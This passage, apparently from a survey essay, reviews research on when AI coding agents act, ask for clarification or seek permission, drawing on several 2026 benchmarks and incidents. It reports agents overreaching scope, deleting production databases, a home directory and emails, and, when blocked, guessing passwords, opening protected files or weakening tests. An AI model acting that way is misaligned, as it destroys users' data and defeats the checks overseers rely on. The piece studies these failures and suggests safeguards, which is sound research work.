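| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% |

In most of the remaining runs, the agent refused, or stopped after writing a plan or doing a dry run. The paper's abstract reports that agents crossed a boundary in 55.8 to 67.8 percent of runs, but this excludes runs in which the agent took no action. Across all runs, the share was 27.0 to 46.3 percent.

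An unclear target hurt performance the most. When the instruction identified the target exactly, 67.9 percent of the runs in which the agent acted were correct and stayed within scope, compared with 8.6 percent when the target was vaguest. At that lower success rate, acting without asking makes sense only if the difference in value between a right and a wrong action is no more than slightly larger than the burden of a question. The agents still acted in 36 to 81 percent of the runs with the vaguest targets, depending on the configuration.

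The agents did ask more as the target became less clear. Ji and colleagues suggest this is because an agent that can see several matching branches has an obvious question to ask the user. Vague wording about the action had a less consistent effect. Claude Code's rate of asking rose from 30 to 63 percent over the first three levels of vagueness, then fell to 50 percent at the last, perhaps because the agent no longer had anything specific to ask about.

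Agents overreached most often when the task involved a mechanism that many services share. They exceeded the intended scope in 60 percent of runs on deployment and traffic control and 77 percent on infrastructure and monitoring, compared with 14 to 38 percent in the other areas.

The researchers based the tasks on documented incidents and tool behaviour. They also describe the 2026 PocketOS incident, in which an agent was reportedly working on a staging environment, a test copy of the system. The instruction didn't limit the agent to that copy, and the agent deleted the company's production database and backups.

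The agents ran unsupervised and two of the three models are small, so these results don't show how often a stronger model would make the same mistakes with a person watching.

### Higher stakes or harder tasks

In theory, an agent that is equally unsure about the target should ask more when a mistake would do more harm. Ji and colleagues come close to testing this by comparing contained and production systems. The agents acted in 65.5 percent of runs when the instruction described a contained system and 64.0 percent when it described a production one. Claude Code's rate of asking rose from 42.0 to 47.1 percent, which Ji and colleagues describe as flat.

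The test may understate how much the stakes affect agents' behavior. Only the wording changed, so an agent that inspected its surroundings saw the same files in both cases and may have discounted the mention of production. The averages also include instructions with an exact target, which give an agent little reason to ask whatever the stakes. Even so, an agent that weighed the stakes should have reacted to them more than these agents did when the target was unclear.

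*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tested ten newer models on tasks involving files, calendars, messages, purchases and code. It contains 48 pairs of scenarios, and the two scenarios in each pair are designed to differ in one feature. In one pair, a user asks to have generated files cleaned up, and the proposed action moves an image to the Trash in one scenario and deletes it permanently in the other. The model chooses whether to act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse.

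The models chose to act 17 to 63 percentage points less often when the action was made irreversible, and 0 to 65 points less often when the stakes were raised. But 13 of the 24 pairs for these two features also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. On the other 11 pairs, the effect of stakes fell from 42 to 12 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, but rose to 76 points for Claude Sonnet 5 and 100 for Claude Opus 4.8. Each feature was tested in only three kinds of situation, so the exact figures may not hold in others.

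Some models therefore respond strongly to stakes when asked to judge an action. But every model stopped to ask less often when it had to do the task with tools. For one model, the rate fell from 47.5 to 4.2 percent.

Some of this drop may be harmless. The models no longer saw the proposed action, so they could choose a safer one that needed no permission, such as moving the image to the Trash. However, the judgment test also listed asking as an option, which may have prompted the models to consider it, and an agent in the middle of a task gets no such reminder.

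There is fairly good evidence that agents ask more when the work is complex or the target is unclear. The evidence that they ask more because a mistake would be worse comes mostly from models judging actions someone else proposed, and it is weak for agents doing the work themselves.

### What an agent gains by asking

Several benchmarks hide requirements from a coding agent and let it ask for them. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 tasks for *SWE-Clar* from software jobs on the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which had paid at least $4,000. The agent receives an incomplete request and some project files, and can ask a simulated client any number of questions. It must then build the software without further help, and it succeeds only if the software passes every acceptance test.

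The researchers ran two models with no questions allowed, with questions, and with the full requirements from the start.

| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

Asking therefore recovered more than half of what the models lost through missing information. The scores without questions probably exaggerate the benefit, because the tests expect particular input and output formats, which an agent that can't ask has to guess. A wrong guess fails the task even if the client could easily have adapted. Of the nine models tested with questions, GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 67 percent.

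*SWE-Clar* doesn't show whether agents would ask on their own, because their instructions tell them to clarify important details. The simulated client is also more reliable than most real ones, since a second model checks each reply for accuracy and completeness. Even with this client, the agents gave wrong answers on 3 to 6 percent of the hidden requirements that it had fully explained.

*SWE-Clar* does not penalize questions, so an agent loses nothing by asking about every detail. *ICAE-Bench* (2026) comes slightly closer to an assistance game by limiting the number of questions, which gives an agent a reason to save them for what matters most.

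*ClarEval* (Li, Wu and Chang, 2026) examined the questions that coding agents ask. It used GPT-4o to alter 750 programming problems in three ways, by removing the goal, removing technical constraints, or replacing a precise term with a vague one. Eleven agents then questioned a scripted user. GPT-5-Coder recovered 95 percent of the missing constraints and needed 1.5 turns on average, while Qwen2.5-Coder needed 2.4.

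The agents found it harder to identify what was missing before the user had said anything more. GPT-5-Coder's first reply covered 66 percent of the missing constraints, compared with 63 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper's text describes this lead as about 20 percentage points, but the reported scores differ by 3. The average number of turns leaves out any constraint an agent never recovered, so an agent that asks only the easy questions can look efficient. Every problem in *ClarEval* has something missing, so it doesn't test whether an agent avoids unnecessary questions when a request is clear.

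### Question tools, planning modes and approval prompts

Whether an agent asks the user when it is unsure depends partly on its harness, the software that gives a model its tools and runs its commands. In Ji and colleagues' test, Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often inside OpenAI's Codex as inside OpenCode, where it more often stopped after a plan or dry run. They suspect that Codex's dedicated tool for asking questions encourages the model to ask, but they didn't test the tool's effect separately.

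Such a tool is not enough by itself. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) tests agents on coding and database tasks, after annotators removed or obscured three to five important facts in each. An agent can recover a fact only by asking a question that targets it. In *HiL-Dynamics*, Trinh, Luu and colleagues (2026) ran commercial products on these tasks and found that the products rarely used their built-in question tools. With three attempts at each task, Codex with GPT-5.5 solved 7 percent and Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7 solved 3 percent. In the original HiL-Bench tests, which used a different harness, agents with full information solved 80 to 90 percent.

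Trinh and colleagues then added an extra question tool and detailed instructions about asking. Codex improved to 53 percent and Claude Code to 15 percent. Codex responded most to a warning that it would fail if it didn't ask, which raised its average from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt. Claude Code responded more to instructions that stopped it from inferring answers from existing code. Every task in the test lacks important facts, so the results don't show how many unnecessary questions the same instructions would cause on complete requests.

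In a planning mode, the agent decides what to do before it changes anything, so stopping to ask a question wastes little finished work. Trinh and colleagues found that some products strongly discourage or prevent questions once implementation begins. This removes the option of waiting to ask until a question turns out to matter, an advantage of assistance in the kitchen example. It also relies on users being able to state their requirements at the start. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) instead begins with a deliberately vague request and reveals further requirements during the work.

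Planning also covers only some of the decisions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 sessions, found that people made about 70 percent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 percent of those about how to do it. The latter include which commands to run, and a bad command can do serious damage even if the agent has understood the goal.

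Claude Code asks for the user's approval by default before it edits files, runs shell commands or reads files outside its starting directory, according to the AI Agent Index's *Claude Code*. The type of action triggers the prompt, regardless of the model's confidence. The user can then allow the action or block it, like the human in the off-switch game, so the prompt is useful only if she can tell a good action from a bad one.

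Many users don't look closely at permission prompts. Ji and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of them. Most of those actions may have been fine, so the figure alone doesn't show carelessness. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) gives more direct evidence. Participants could set rules in advance for what an agent may do, but for most rules they chose to have the agent ask each time. They then approved many actions that went beyond their original requests.

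People are warier of some actions than others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) surveyed software practitioners and found that 69 percent were less likely to grant permission to delete files, and 62 percent said they would never allow access to sensitive data. If agents asked permission only for such actions, they would interrupt people less often, and people might give more attention to each request.

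Users can also switch off the approval prompts. Anthropic found that new Claude Code users let it run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9 percent of turns versus 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change from approving each step to monitoring the work. Users who monitor can correct a bad edit afterward, but they can't recover deleted data that had no backup.

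Finally, a user's reply has to answer everything the agent asked. When Pochampally's agents asked only for permission, the reply "Yes, go ahead with that action" resolved the request 97.5 percent of the time. It worked much less reliably when the agent had asked for both permission and a missing fact, since "yes" doesn't supply the fact.

### When nobody can answer

Some agents run for hours unattended. Osmani, in *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, describes modes in Codex and Claude Code that keep an agent planning, acting and testing until it meets a condition set in advance. Anthropic's two studies cover interactive sessions and, according to the second, the non-interactive use it excludes is a substantial share of activity. The rates of asking in Claude Code therefore don't apply to unattended runs.

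When no one is available to answer, the agent has to either guess or leave a step undone. In the Portland flight example, booking Oregon at once was worth 4 and doing nothing is worth 0, so the agent should still book. If a wrong booking were worth −50 instead of −20, booking would be worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2, and the agent should leave the flight for the user to decide later. An agent therefore has a reason to stop when a wrong guess would do serious harm, even if no one will answer its question.

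Coding agents don't always stop when they should. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) tested how they respond to deliberately blocked steps, such as files they had no permission to read. In some runs, the agents tried to guess passwords, open protected files or weaken the tests.

Other failures happen because the agent doesn't realize it might be wrong. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, gave ten models chains of 20 coding requests with no feedback between them. The requests were detailed, so ambiguity was not the main difficulty. On average, the agents completed 51 percent of the chains. They submitted work once their own tests passed, even if those tests had missed a mistake, and then built on the faulty code. When asked whether a finished piece of code was correct, models were right only 53 percent of the time. Telling the agents about each failed request and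 allowing one repair raised the share of completed chains to 59 percent.

Even a model that is willing to ask questions won't ask about a mistake it doesn't suspect. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes an agent running GPT-5.6 Sol that got a file path wrong and deleted the user's home directory. In another case, an agent deleted a user's emails after summarising its conversation history and losing her instruction to wait for approval.

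Ji and colleagues suggest a safeguard for such cases that doesn't depend on the model. The operating system would block destructive commands or hold them until a person confirms. This might leave an unattended run idle until morning, but it would keep the files from being deleted.
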